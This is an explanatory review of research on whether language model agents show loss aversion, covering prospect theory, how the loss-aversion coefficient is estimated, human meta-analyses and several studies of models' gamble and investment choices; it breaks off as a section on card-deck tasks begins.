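# Do language model agents show loss aversion and the disposition effect in repeated decisions?

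## Loss aversion, reference points and language model agents

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse person turns down a coin flip that wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails, although anyone who played it often enough should come out ahead. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the idea part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. Economists have since applied loss aversion to wages, house prices, voting and share trading, where it is one proposed explanation of the disposition effect, the habit of selling assets that stand at a gain more readily than those that stand at a loss.

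Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make choices of this kind too. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports that the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them through dedicated accounts. These models learned from text that people wrote, including a large literature on people's biases, so they may have picked up the same habits. They may instead work out the average payoffs and choose accordingly. To find out, researchers give models the gambles, investment games and card tasks that psychologists first designed for people. Interpreting the answers takes some theory, because a refused bet can have several causes.

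### Prospect theory

The usual benchmark for a bet is its expected value, the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the coin flip above, that is 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = +$5. Over 100 flips the average total is +$500, with roughly a 31% chance of ending behind, and over 1,000 flips that chance drops to about 7%. Expected value is therefore a sensible standard for someone who faces many small bets, none of them ruinous, though a household betting its savings has better reasons to refuse a favorable bet. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) count loss aversion as a bias on similar grounds in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, because gaining and losing the same sum should matter equally, especially when the stakes are small.

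Under prospect theory, people evaluate changes from a reference point, the level from which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss, rather than their total wealth. Suppose an investor buys a share at $50, watches it climb to $70 and then sees it fall to $60. She is $10 up from the purchase price but $10 down from the peak, and the theory has no formula for which level she will use. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) place this choice in a "framing" phase that comes before any valuation, and they acknowledge that no formal theory of framing exists. Anyone who tests for loss aversion therefore has to assume a reference point, and a wrong assumption can make a gain look like a loss.

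Once the reference point is fixed at zero, a value function turns each gain or loss x into a subjective value. The 1992 paper, which revised the original theory, gives it this form:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β set the curvature of the value function. When they are below 1, the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100, which Tversky and Kahneman call diminishing sensitivity. The multiplier λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. The chooser weighs losses and gains equally when λ = 1, is loss averse when λ is above 1, and is gain seeking when λ is below 1.

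Probabilities bend as well. People treat a probability p as if it were a decision weight w(p), which for gains is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and for losses, w⁻(p), has the same shape with δ in place of γ. With the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated (α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61, δ = 0.69), a 5% chance of winning counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%. A bet that wins x with probability p and otherwise loses y then scores

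V = w⁺(p) × v(x) + w⁻(1 − p) × v(−y)

and the chooser accepts it if V is above zero.

Many studies of language models use a simpler version with no curvature or probability weighting, so λ is the only parameter. In that version the coin flip scores 0.5 × 110 − 2.25 × 0.5 × 100 = 55 − 112.5 = −57.5, and the chooser refuses it. The break-even gain is $225, and it rises to about $274 when curvature and probability weighting are included. Because the same λ implies different behaviour depending on what else the formula contains, comparing coefficients from different studies requires caution.

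The simplified version also lets a researcher estimate λ directly from the point at which an agent starts refusing gambles. Yechiam and Tarabeih hold the gain at $6 and raise the possible loss by $1 at a time. If an agent accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its λ is between 6/5 and 6/4, and they use the midpoint, 1.35.

### Telling the patterns apart

A chooser who refuses the $110/$100 flip may be loss averse, may dislike uncertainty of any kind, or may have answered at random. The pairs below distinguish between these explanations.

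| Pattern | Options | Telltale choice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Nothing, or a flip for +$110 or −$100; then a sure $100, or a flip for $210 or $0 | Refuses the flip when it can lose money, takes it when it cannot |
| Risk aversion | A sure $50, or a flip for $110 or $0 | Takes the sure $50, although the flip averages $55 |
| Risk seeking among losses | A sure loss of $50, or a flip that loses $110 or nothing | Takes the flip, although it loses $55 on average |
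| Noise | Any of these pairs, offered again | Gives a different answer |

The test for loss aversion adds $100 to every outcome. Since λ multiplies only losses, it has no effect once no outcome is below zero. Tversky and Kahneman ran a check of this type. They used subjects' choices to find the gain that would make a coin flip between −$50 and that gain as attractive as a flip between −$20 and +$50. To offset the extra $30 of loss, the gain had to rise by $62. When $70 was added to every outcome, which removed all losses, a $30 drop in the lower prize required only a $29 rise in the higher one. The weakness of such a check is again the reference point, because someone who already thinks of the sure $100 as theirs will see $0 as a loss.

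Choices among losses alone cannot reveal λ, because it multiplies the value of every option equally and cancels out. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that only bets that mix gains with losses identify it. A trader who gambles to avoid a certain loss may therefore have a λ of exactly 1. Loss chasing, or raising the share of one's money at stake after a loss, is a separate matter, since it concerns how one result changes the next bet.

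People show several of these patterns together. The median subject in the 1992 experiment valued a coin flip for $100 or nothing at $36, less than its $50 average. The same subject would accept a certain loss of up to $42 to avoid a coin flip that would lose $100 or nothing, and so preferred the gamble to a certain loss of $50. Both attitudes reversed at long odds. The median subject valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, although the average gain or loss was only $5. This is roughly why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Of the 25 subjects, 22 showed this whole fourfold pattern. Caution about one kind of bet barely predicted caution about another, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that their data contained no general trait of risk aversion. Calling a person or a model "risk averse" is therefore not very informative unless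 we name the kind of bet.

Noisy answers can be mistaken for loss aversion. When the 1992 subjects valued the same bets again in a later session, the two sets of valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average. A language model agent that answers at random refuses half of all favourable flips, so if the experimenter offers mostly favourable flips, those refusals look like loss aversion. Adding some clearly bad bets helps, because a random agent accepts them as often as favourable ones.

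### How loss averse are people?

Researchers usually compare models with a human λ of 2.25, the median from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford whom Tversky and Kahneman paid a flat $25 each for three one-hour sessions. The same students' direct answers about mixed bets point to a slightly lower figure. To accept an even chance of losing $25, they wanted a possible gain of $61; for $50 they wanted $101, for $100 they wanted $202, and for $150 they wanted $280. The ratios of gain to loss fall from 2.4 to 1.9. Putting the $202 answer through the full formula, with its curvature and probability weights, gives a λ of about 1.7, so even in the founding experiment the fitted coefficient does not quite agree with the students' direct answers.

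The earlier evidence was even weaker. In *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, Collins quotes the psychologist Eldad Yechiam, who observed that Kahneman and Tversky argued strongly for loss aversion in their 1979 paper without reporting any experiment to support it.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. They found a mean loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In the 2021 working paper, they report that the raw estimates have a median of 1.69, with a long tail of high values that pulls up the average, and that about 94% of the estimates are above 1.

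Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart collected the original choice data wherever they could get it and fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of it, rather than averaging other researchers' published estimates. According to Brown and colleagues, this left 19 estimates from 17 articles, with an average λ of 1.31. The narrower sample is a real drawback, but the method avoids one problem, which is that λs fitted with different formulas are not the same quantity.

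The lowest figure comes from Yechiam and Dana Zeif, who reanalysed the data that Brown and colleagues assembled. They looked only at lotteries whose possible gains and losses were equal in size and did not appear in a fixed order, and found a λ of 1.07, which they could not distinguish from 1. Yechiam and Tarabeih report this result, and Yechiam is a party to the dispute.

Equal sizes matter because people may judge each amount against the others on the screen. Many experiments offer gains of up to, say, $40 but losses of only up to $20. Someone who judges amounts this way will see a $20 loss as the worst loss and a $20 gain as middling, and will seem loss averse for that reason alone. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested this by changing the ranges that people saw in four experiments, and found loss aversion, neutrality and the reverse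 of loss aversion.

Wording has a similar effect. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, compare two versions of a bet with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. When experimenters asked people whether they would play it, 45% said yes. When different experimenters offered it as a choice against "$0 with certainty", 78% took it. The payoffs were identical, so a single λ cannot account for both results.

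Defenders of loss aversion reply that it is real but varies with the person and the situation. The best-known reply is a 2020 paper by Kellen Mrkva and colleagues. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat their work, by Zeif and Yechiam in 2022, and marks the outcome as mixed. Zeif and Yechiam obtained the original result with the original procedure, but they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five further studies, with 2,001 participants, that presented symmetric gains and losses in random order.

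The low estimates are more relevant to most tests on language models, because those tests use small, stylised sums. A model with a λ of 1.2 looks far less loss averse than people if the human figure is 2.25, and slightly more loss averse if it is 1.07. The best comparison is with people who answered the same questions in the same format. If a study lacks such a group, its claim that a model is "less biased than humans" deserves little weight. The comparison with expected value, λ = 1, does not depend on which human estimate is right.

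### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. To make it gamble, a researcher writes a prompt that sets out the rules, describes the options and asks for an answer such as "A" or "B". A single question like this is a survey item. The model becomes an agent when it chooses actions over several steps and sees their results. In each round, a program reads the model's answer, calculates the payoff, adds it to a written history of the game and sends the longer prompt back for the next round.

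The model's only memory of the game is the text in its prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih carried nothing over from one run to the next. Marks and Vollberg compared prompts that contained a single gamble with prompts that began with a growing list of the model's earlier trials and answers. The experimenter also controls which reference points are available. An agent can hardly use a purchase price as its reference point if the history includes only current prices, and a running total in every message may lead it to measure each result from the starting balance. Such differences in the prompt may be enough to make two experiments on the same model disagree.

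Yechiam and Tarabeih ran 100 separate sessions per condition with GPT-4o and with Qwen2.5-72B, with some randomness in the output, and treated each session as a participant. A hundred sessions show how consistently one model answers one wording. They are much weaker evidence about other wordings than a hundred people would be about other people, and they don't show how another model would answer.

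"Aversion" here means a pattern of choice, not a feeling. The same is true for people, whose λ researchers infer from the bets they take. Marks and Vollberg measured models' choices separately from their ratings of feelings. They asked nine models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway down. This difference largely disappeared in the models' choices, and the ratings did not reliably predict those choices better than the amounts of money did. Marks and Vollberg add that the ratings show how a model expresses money in the language of feeling when asked, and are not evidence that it feels anything.

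Models also differ in how they reach an answer and how their developers trained them. A conversational model answers immediately. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning first, so it can compute the coin flip's average payoff of +$5 before it answers. RL fine-tuning is further training by reinforcement learning, which makes answers or actions that earn more reward more likely. Rewarding the money won in the game favours choices with a high average payoff, while rewarding a human rater's approval favours whatever the rater likes, which may well be caution.

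## How models weigh gains and losses in stated gambles

The most direct test of loss aversion is to offer a model one bet at a time, with the odds and amounts stated, and record whether it accepts. The model doesn't have to learn the payoffs and usually has no balance to protect, so its answers should reflect how heavily it weighs losses. Estimating λ from these yes-or-no answers is the hard part.

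### From choices to a coefficient

The threshold method of Yechiam and Tarabeih uses a series of coin flips, each with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of between $2 and $7. If a respondent accepts the flip with a $4 loss but refuses the one with a $5 loss, the loss-aversion coefficient λ lies between 1.2 (6/5) and 1.5 (6/4), and the estimate is the midpoint, 1.35.

This is easy to check but coarse, since whole-dollar steps allow only a handful of values.

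| Largest loss accepted | Smallest loss refused | λ |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $3 | 2.50 |
| $3 | $4 | 1.75 |
| $4 | $5 | 1.35 |
| $5 | $6 | 1.10 |
| $6 | $7 | 0.93 |

A model that follows expected value accepts the $5 flip and refuses the $7 one. The $6 flip averages zero, so either answer is correct, but refusing it gives a λ of 1.10 and accepting it gives 0.93. No set of answers gives exactly 1. When Yechiam and Tarabeih asked GPT-4o these questions with no other material in the prompt, its average λ was 1.09, which they describe as a very minor loss-aversion bias. An unbiased model that refused the $6 flip would score almost the same, at 1.10.

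Other researchers mostly fit a curve. They collect many choices and assume that the probability of choosing option A over option B depends on the difference in value between them:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ[V(A) − V(B)]))

Here μ measures how consistently the model chooses the option it values more. At μ = 0 it picks at random, and at a very high μ it always picks that option. Researchers then find the values of λ and μ, and often of the curvature and probability weights, that best reproduce the choices.

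*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) shows algebraically that when every outcome is a loss, a model's loss aversion (λ) can't be estimated separately from its sensitivity to differences in value (μ). Suppose a model chooses between losing $4 for certain and a coin flip that loses $10 or nothing. Without curvature or probability weights, the sure loss is worth −4λ and the flip −5λ. The difference is λ, so the model takes the sure loss with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μλ)). A model with λ = 2 and μ = 1 does so 88% of the time, and so does a model with λ = 1 and μ = 2. More questions of this kind don't help, because λ and μ only appear multiplied together.

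The two models respond differently to a bet that mixes gains and losses. A coin flip that wins $6 or loses $5 is worth 3 − 2.5λ, where λ is the weight on losses relative to gains, and refusing it is worth zero. The first model accepts this bet 12% of the time, and the second accepts it 73% of the time.

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, each in an all-gain and an all-loss version. Because no gamble mixed gains with losses, their data cannot be used to estimate λ, the weight a model gives to losses relative to gains. They instead fitted μ, a parameter for choice consistency, separately for gains and losses, and used the ratio of the two values as a stand-in for loss aversion. That ratio measures whether a model chooses more consistently among losses than among gains, not whether it refuses bets that might lose money. Their main result, that reasoning models follow expected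 value far more closely than conversational ones, does not depend on the ratio.

### Nine models, mostly close to neutral

The widest set of λ estimates comes from Marks and Vollberg, who tested nine models in June 2026. They simulated 30 participants per model, each of whom made 90 choices between a coin-flip gamble and a sure amount. A third of the gambles mixed a gain with a loss, a third offered only gains and a third only losses, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Each gamble came in a separate prompt, so the model had no earlier amounts to compare it with. This rules out the range effects that Walasek and Stewart found in people.

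The λs below come from the mixed gambles alone. The other columns cover all three kinds of gamble and show the share the model took when the average payoff was better than, worse than or equal to the sure amount.

| Model | λ | Gamble better | Gamble worse | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 32% | 23% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
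| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 73% | 21% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 83% | 54% | 57% |

Seven of the nine λ values lie between 1.03 and 1.19. The highest (1.59) and lowest (0.88) come from the two models whose choices the formula fits worst. Llama 4 Maverick turned down most gambles of every kind, including two thirds of the good ones, and GPT-4o mini took more than half of the bad ones. The full range therefore overstates how much the models differ in loss aversion.

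All nine models score far below the classic human figure of 2.25, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between the two low estimates of 1.07 and 1.31. Marks and Vollberg did not test people on the same gambles.

### Why prospect theory can fit without loss aversion

Prospect theory nevertheless described the choices of eight of the nine models better than any rival formula, including one based on expected value alone. The last column of the table shows why this isn't evidence for loss aversion. When a gamble and a sure amount have the same average payoff, the expected-value formula predicts that a model will choose either one equally often, but most of the models took the sure amount. Prospect theory can reproduce this with a λ barely above 1, which makes an even bet very slightly unattractive.

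The effect is clearest in a second task, in which Marks and Vollberg had GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decide whether to buy a share before news that was equally likely to raise or lower its price. In three of the six conditions, the models bought every share with a positive average return and none with a negative one. They also declined all 184 shares, out of 1,350, whose average return was zero. The expected-value formula correctly predicts 86% of these choices, missing only the ties. Prospect theory predicts all of them with a λ of 1.11, but Marks and Vollberg decline to interpret that number because any λ slightly above 1 would fit equally well. Preferring the sure option when both options have the same average return is enough to explain the data, and it doesn't lower the model's average return.

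Probability weighting can also produce a good fit. It played no part in Marks and Vollberg's study, where all the odds were even, but it matters in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025). Wang, Lin and colleagues gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an established economics experiment, 256 times each. They told the five open models not to reason, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, so the results describe quick answers. They accepted a fit if its average error was at most 0.20 and it improved on random guessing by at least 0.10 on a standard scale. They then repeated the test on the open models with verbal odds such as "highly likely".

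| Model | λ with numerical odds | γ (probability weighting) | Acceptable fit | λ with verbal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.75 | No | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.58 | Yes | 0.01 to 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 3.65 | Yes | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 0.90 | No | 1.92 to 2.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 0.87 | Yes | 0.95 to 2.01 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | 2.89 | Yes | Not tested |
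| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.81 | Yes | Not tested |

Among the five models with an acceptable fit, λ ranges from 0.01 to 4.00. Qwen2.5-7B is one of the five, but its λ is practically zero, which would mean that it ignores losses altogether. Its γ of 3.65 has to account for much of its behaviour instead. At that value, a 50% chance counts as about 13% and a 10% chance as almost nothing. Such a high γ means that the model disregards long shots, but it does not measure how the model weighs a loss against a gain.

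### Estimates that move with the wording

There are good reasons to distrust the individual λs in that table. Only seven of the 35 lottery pairs involve losses. In the first, one option wins $25 or loses $4 and the other wins $30 or loses $21. The amounts then change until the last pair, where the first option wins $1 or loses $8 and the second wins $30 or loses $11. If values are linear, every λ between about 0.3 and 1.5 leads to the same seven choices: the first option in the first pair and the second option in all the others. A consistent chooser would therefore choose the same way with Mistral's λ of 0.57 as with Qwen2.5-32B's 1.21, so the difference between the two estimates has to come from how often each model strayed from its usual answer. The formula also fixes μ at 1, so any inconsistency affects the estimates of λ and the other parameters.

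Verbal odds changed the estimates further. The researchers first measured what probability each model took a phrase to mean, then chose pairs of phrases to replace the original numbers. λ for Qwen2.5-32B moved between 0.95 and 2.01, and for Qwen2.5-7B it went from the bottom of the permitted range to the top. In one round, only the all-gain lotteries used verbal odds, and the seven pairs with losses kept their numbers. Mistral's λ still fell from 0.57 to 0.01. Either the estimate depends heavily on how the rest of the formula fits, or earlier answers, which stayed in the prompt, influenced later ones.

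Some of the shift in choices may occur because the wording changed the odds. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced odds of 10% and 90%, but the model's measured interpretations of those phrases were roughly 32% and 68%. Changing a choice in response to different odds is not inconsistent.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B in a gambling game. With a neutral prompt, the model's λ was 1.54. λ dropped to 0.80 whether the prompt gave the model the identity of Joseph or Kelly, so gender made no difference, but having a name apparently turned loss aversion into gain seeking. Yee and Koh, cited by Rui Wang and colleagues, found little loss aversion in models unless the prompt conditioned them heavily.

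Even the λ of 1.54 overstates Qwen's loss aversion at the amounts it faced. Corazzini and colleagues interpret it to mean that a gain must be about 1.5 times the loss to offset it. But their formula also raises gains to the power 1.062 and losses to the power 0.932, so losses weigh less relative to equal gains as the amounts grow. For an amount of 20, the smallest in the game, a loss weighs only about 4% more than a gain. For an amount of 100, it weighs about 15% less. The fitted model is therefore roughly neutral or gain seeking over most of the amounts Qwen faced, and a loss weighs 1.54 times as much as a gain only at a stake of 1.

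The text surrounding a gamble can change a model's λ even when the question stays the same. Marks and Vollberg fitted λ to all of Kimi K2.5's choices and got 1.07 when each gamble came alone, 1.18 when the prompt included the model's earlier answers and 1.28 when all the gambles appeared in one list. Including the earlier answers also made Kimi choose less well. It took 74% of the better gambles and 26% of the worse ones, compared with 94% and 10% when it saw each gamble alone. GPT-5 nano hardly changed, with λs between 1.005 and 1.04. An agent normally has its own history in the prompt, so a λ from isolated questions may predict its behavior poorly.

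### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1

Estimates also differ between generations of one model family. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released between March 2023 and April 2025. Each model played 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure amount and a coin flip. It started with 500 points, was told to earn as many as possible, and saw the result of every choice. The comparison group was 747 people who had played a visual version of the game for money.

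The average λ fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had averages in between, which the researchers could not distinguish from the human group's. Ignoring curvature, a λ of 0.57 means GPT-4.1 would accept a gamble with even chances of winning 40 points and losing 70.

GPT-4.1 probably does not underweight losses as much as its average λ of 0.57 implies. The fitting procedure allowed no λ below 0.5, so most sessions ended at or near the limit, which often happens when the data are not enough to estimate a parameter well. The fit also pooled the mixed gambles with the all-loss ones. Marks and Vollberg warn that in such a pooled fit, λ partly reflects how consistently a model chooses among losses compared with gains. If GPT-4.1 was less consistent among losses, its λ would fall for that reason alone. Its overall rate of gambling was very close to 55%, the rate for someone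 who follows expected value.

The fall in λ across generations is more believable than the final estimate of 0.57, because the share of mixed gambles that the models accepted rose with every generation, and that result does not depend on any formula. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that newer alignment training rewards answers that people find helpful, and that in a numerical task the helpful answer is the one with the higher average payoff. That explanation would account for a fall in λ towards 1, but not a fall to 0.57, which is proportionally about as far below neutral as 1.75 is above it.

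### Do models copy loss aversion from people?

Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that models copy what people do, even when the training text presents it as an error. This could explain why some models are loss averse even if training pushes them towards expected value. An earlier view held that models should not be loss averse and should choose more rationally than people, because their training text includes probability theory, economics and many explanations of why biases are mistakes. Yechiam and Tarabeih trace that view to a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues on the economic rationality of GPT. They tested their own explanation in four studies with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B.

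The first study tested whether a currency's popularity would sway the model's choices, and involved no losses. The prompt described two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with exactly the same value, but added that people prefer one of them, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and so was always worth 10. To control for a general preference for sure amounts, Yechiam and Tarabeih compared choices when the sure amount was in the popular currency with choices when it was in the other one. Popularity swayed 37.5% of the sessions when the sure amount was 10, the same value as the lottery, and 17% when it was 5, half the lottery's value.

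Favouring the popular currency might be sensible, because people could have some unstated reason for liking it. The second study removed that reason by using a prompt that reported people choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would make that choice if the currencies were equal, so it reveals no preference for Tenits, yet the models favoured them about as strongly as before. In every session, GPT-4o's written answer included the inference that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

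The third study examined loss aversion with the ladder of coin flips. Before answering, the model read about a fictitious experiment. In one version, most participants refused any flip with a possible loss of $4 or more. In the other, most accepted every flip up to and including the even bet at $6. The experiment was said to have either 10,583 participants or 43.

In the fourth study, each model read the title and abstract of one of three real meta-analyses of human loss aversion: Brown and colleagues (mean λ of 1.96), Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (1.31), or Yechiam and Zeif (1.07). In a separate run, GPT-4o also read the full papers, which were too long for Qwen to handle well. The λs for the third study and for the two extremes of the fourth were as follows.

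| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse majority, 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse majority, 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking majority, 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking majority, 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting λ = 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting λ = 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Full paper reporting λ = 1.96 | 1.52 | Not tested |
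| Full paper reporting λ = 1.07 | 1.08 | Not tested |

In the third study, Qwen's answers nearly matched the majority's choices. The loss-averse majority accepted a loss of $3 and refused one of $4, which gives a λ of 1.75 by the threshold method, and Qwen scored 1.74. The gain-seeking majority had a λ of 0.93, and Qwen scored 0.93 or 0.94. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but much less. The size of the experiment made no significant difference, although the behaviour of 43 people is weak evidence about anyone else.

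The abstracts affected GPT-4o more than Qwen, reversing the earlier order. GPT-4o accepted 105% more bets after reading Yechiam and Zeif's abstract than after reading Brown and colleagues', while for Qwen the difference was 9%. For both models, the abstract by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart produced results between these two. With full papers, GPT-4o's difference shrank to 51%. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on a bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a model that reads about the bias then displays it.

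The fourth study is weaker support for this than it looks from the numbers. Its prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", which included the finding that people weigh losses nearly twice as heavily as gains. The models may have answered like those people simply because they were following the instruction. The warning that loss aversion is a bias was also weak. Yechiam and Tarabeih point to Brown and colleagues' description of it as "disproportionate", but that is far from advice to avoid it. The third study did not restrict the models to the information provided, so it is better evidence of copying, but its prompt never called the participants' behaviour a bias. A fairer test of the claim would ask for the model's own best decision and state plainly that loss aversion is a mistake.

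All four studies also put the human behaviour into the prompt, but the question about origins is what models absorb during training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to answering it, reporting that cognitive biases in models arise mainly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on general text, and that models largely keep them when fine-tuned on a different set of instructions. This fits the idea that biases come from human writing, but it does not show that descriptions of loss aversion in particular produce loss aversion.

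Training on general text may even lead models to rate gains more strongly than losses. When Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate feelings about money, a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained also gave stronger ratings to gains. On a scale from −50 to +50, its fitted ratings averaged +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the model may have picked up this tendency from written language, in which positive words outnumber negative ones. They treat the result as preliminary because it comes from a single model and an earlier version of their prompt.

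Some evidence also supports the view that training text makes models more rational. Without any added material, GPT-4o's choices on the ladder were almost what expected value prescribes, and most of the nine models in the June 2026 tests took nearly all the good gambles and few of the bad ones. In the currency experiment, copying fell by more than half when it became expensive. On the ladder, however, the reported behaviour influenced GPT-4o most at a possible loss of $5, where refusing gives up 50 cents on average, rather than at the even bet, where refusing gives up nothing on average.

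Yechiam and Tarabeih also weakened the copying by having GPT-4o answer all the coin flips together instead of one after another. The reported behaviour of other people then affected only its answer to the even bet. GPT-4o had evidently learned from its training text both how to work out an average payoff and how people tend to choose, and the layout of the questions affected which of the two it used.

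## How agents react to losses in repeated investments, card decks and bandits

Losses in a repeated game give an agent evidence about its options, unlike losses in a gamble with stated odds. A run of losses may mean that a deck of cards is bad, or that an option that used to pay has stopped paying. An agent can misread this evidence even if it gives losses neither too much nor too little weight. Results from repeated games are therefore harder to interpret than choices between single gambles, and several of them have little to do with loss aversion.

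### Investing with frequent or infrequent feedback

Myopic loss aversion is the easiest case because the investor knows the odds and only the reporting of results changes. An investor who checks a fund every day sees many losing days. If she checks once a year, gains have offset many of those losses, so a loss-averse investor should be willing to hold more of the fund.

Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters ran an experiment in 1997 with a bet that has a one in three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and otherwise loses the stake. One group of people chose a stake and saw the result every round. Another group fixed its stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The group with less feedback staked more.

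The simple version of prospect theory, in which λ is the only parameter, shows when this should happen. A $1 stake in a single round is worth

(1/3) × 2.50 − (2/3) × λ × 1 = 0.83 − 0.67λ

which is positive only if λ is below 1.25. Three rounds at $1 each have four possible totals.

| Wins in three rounds | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/27 | +$7.50 |
| 2 | 6/27 | +$4.00 |
| 1 | 12/27 | +$0.50 |
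| 0 | 8/27 | −$3.00 |

One win more than pays for two losses, so the chance of ending behind drops from 67% to 30%. Judged as a package, the three rounds are worth

(1 × 7.50 + 6 × 4.00 + 12 × 0.50)/27 − λ × (8 × 3.00)/27 = 1.39 − 0.89λ

which is positive if λ is below about 1.56.

Feedback frequency therefore matters only to someone whose λ lies between 1.25 and 1.56. With a λ of 1, the single round is worth 17 cents and the package 50 cents, three times as much, and the agent accepts both. With a λ of 2.25, it refuses both. Adding the curvature and probability weights of Tversky and Kahneman's median subject moves the limits to about 1.3 and 1.7, but that subject, with a λ of 2.25, still refuses both. The classic human λ of 2.25 therefore doesn't by itself explain why people bet more when they get feedback less often. Some people must have a lower λ, or something outside the formula must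 affect their choices. The formula also implies that people stake everything or nothing, whereas participants often stake part of their money.

How often language models see results should mostly have no effect on whether they accept the bet. Eight of the nine models that Marks and Vollberg tested had a λ below 1.25 and should accept it however often they see results. The ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, was just above 1.56 and should refuse it in both forms. Kimi K2.5 fell between 1.25 and 1.56, where the frequency of results should matter, when all its gambles appeared in one list. In the share-buying task, with earlier trials in the prompt, its λ was 1.007 (95% interval 1.002 to 1.029). The share-buying estimate is more relevant to an agent that can see its own record as it trades.

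*Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited*, a master's thesis by Zhilin Wang (Utrecht University, 2025), appears to be the only direct test on a model, and it does report the effect. It repeated the Gneezy and Potters design with people and with agents based on DeepSeek, and found myopic loss aversion in both. When people could consult DeepSeek, those who took its advice stuck more to their existing choice, and those who rejected it showed the reverse of the usual feedback effect. A thesis on a single model family is weak evidence, and DeepSeek may have recognised a famous experiment and answered as its participants did. Measuring the same model's λ with ordinary mixed gambles would help to test this, because a λ near 1 alongside a feedback effect would suggest imitation.

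Models' answers do seem to reflect the relevant theory. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026, *Acta Psychologica Sinica*) compared bets that could be played once with bets that could be played many times. Like people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more cautious about a single play. For GPT-3.5, the odds of accepting were about 1.8 times as high when the bet was repeated. When Zhou and colleagues used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write out the reasons for such choices, it gave different strategies for one play and for many. These results don't establish myopic loss aversion, because repetition makes ending behind less likely, as with the $110/$100 coin flip, and that may matter even to an agent with no special dislike of losses. Gneezy and Potters avoided this problem by keeping the number of rounds the same for everyone and varying only how people chose stakes and saw results.

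### Choosing cards from good and bad decks

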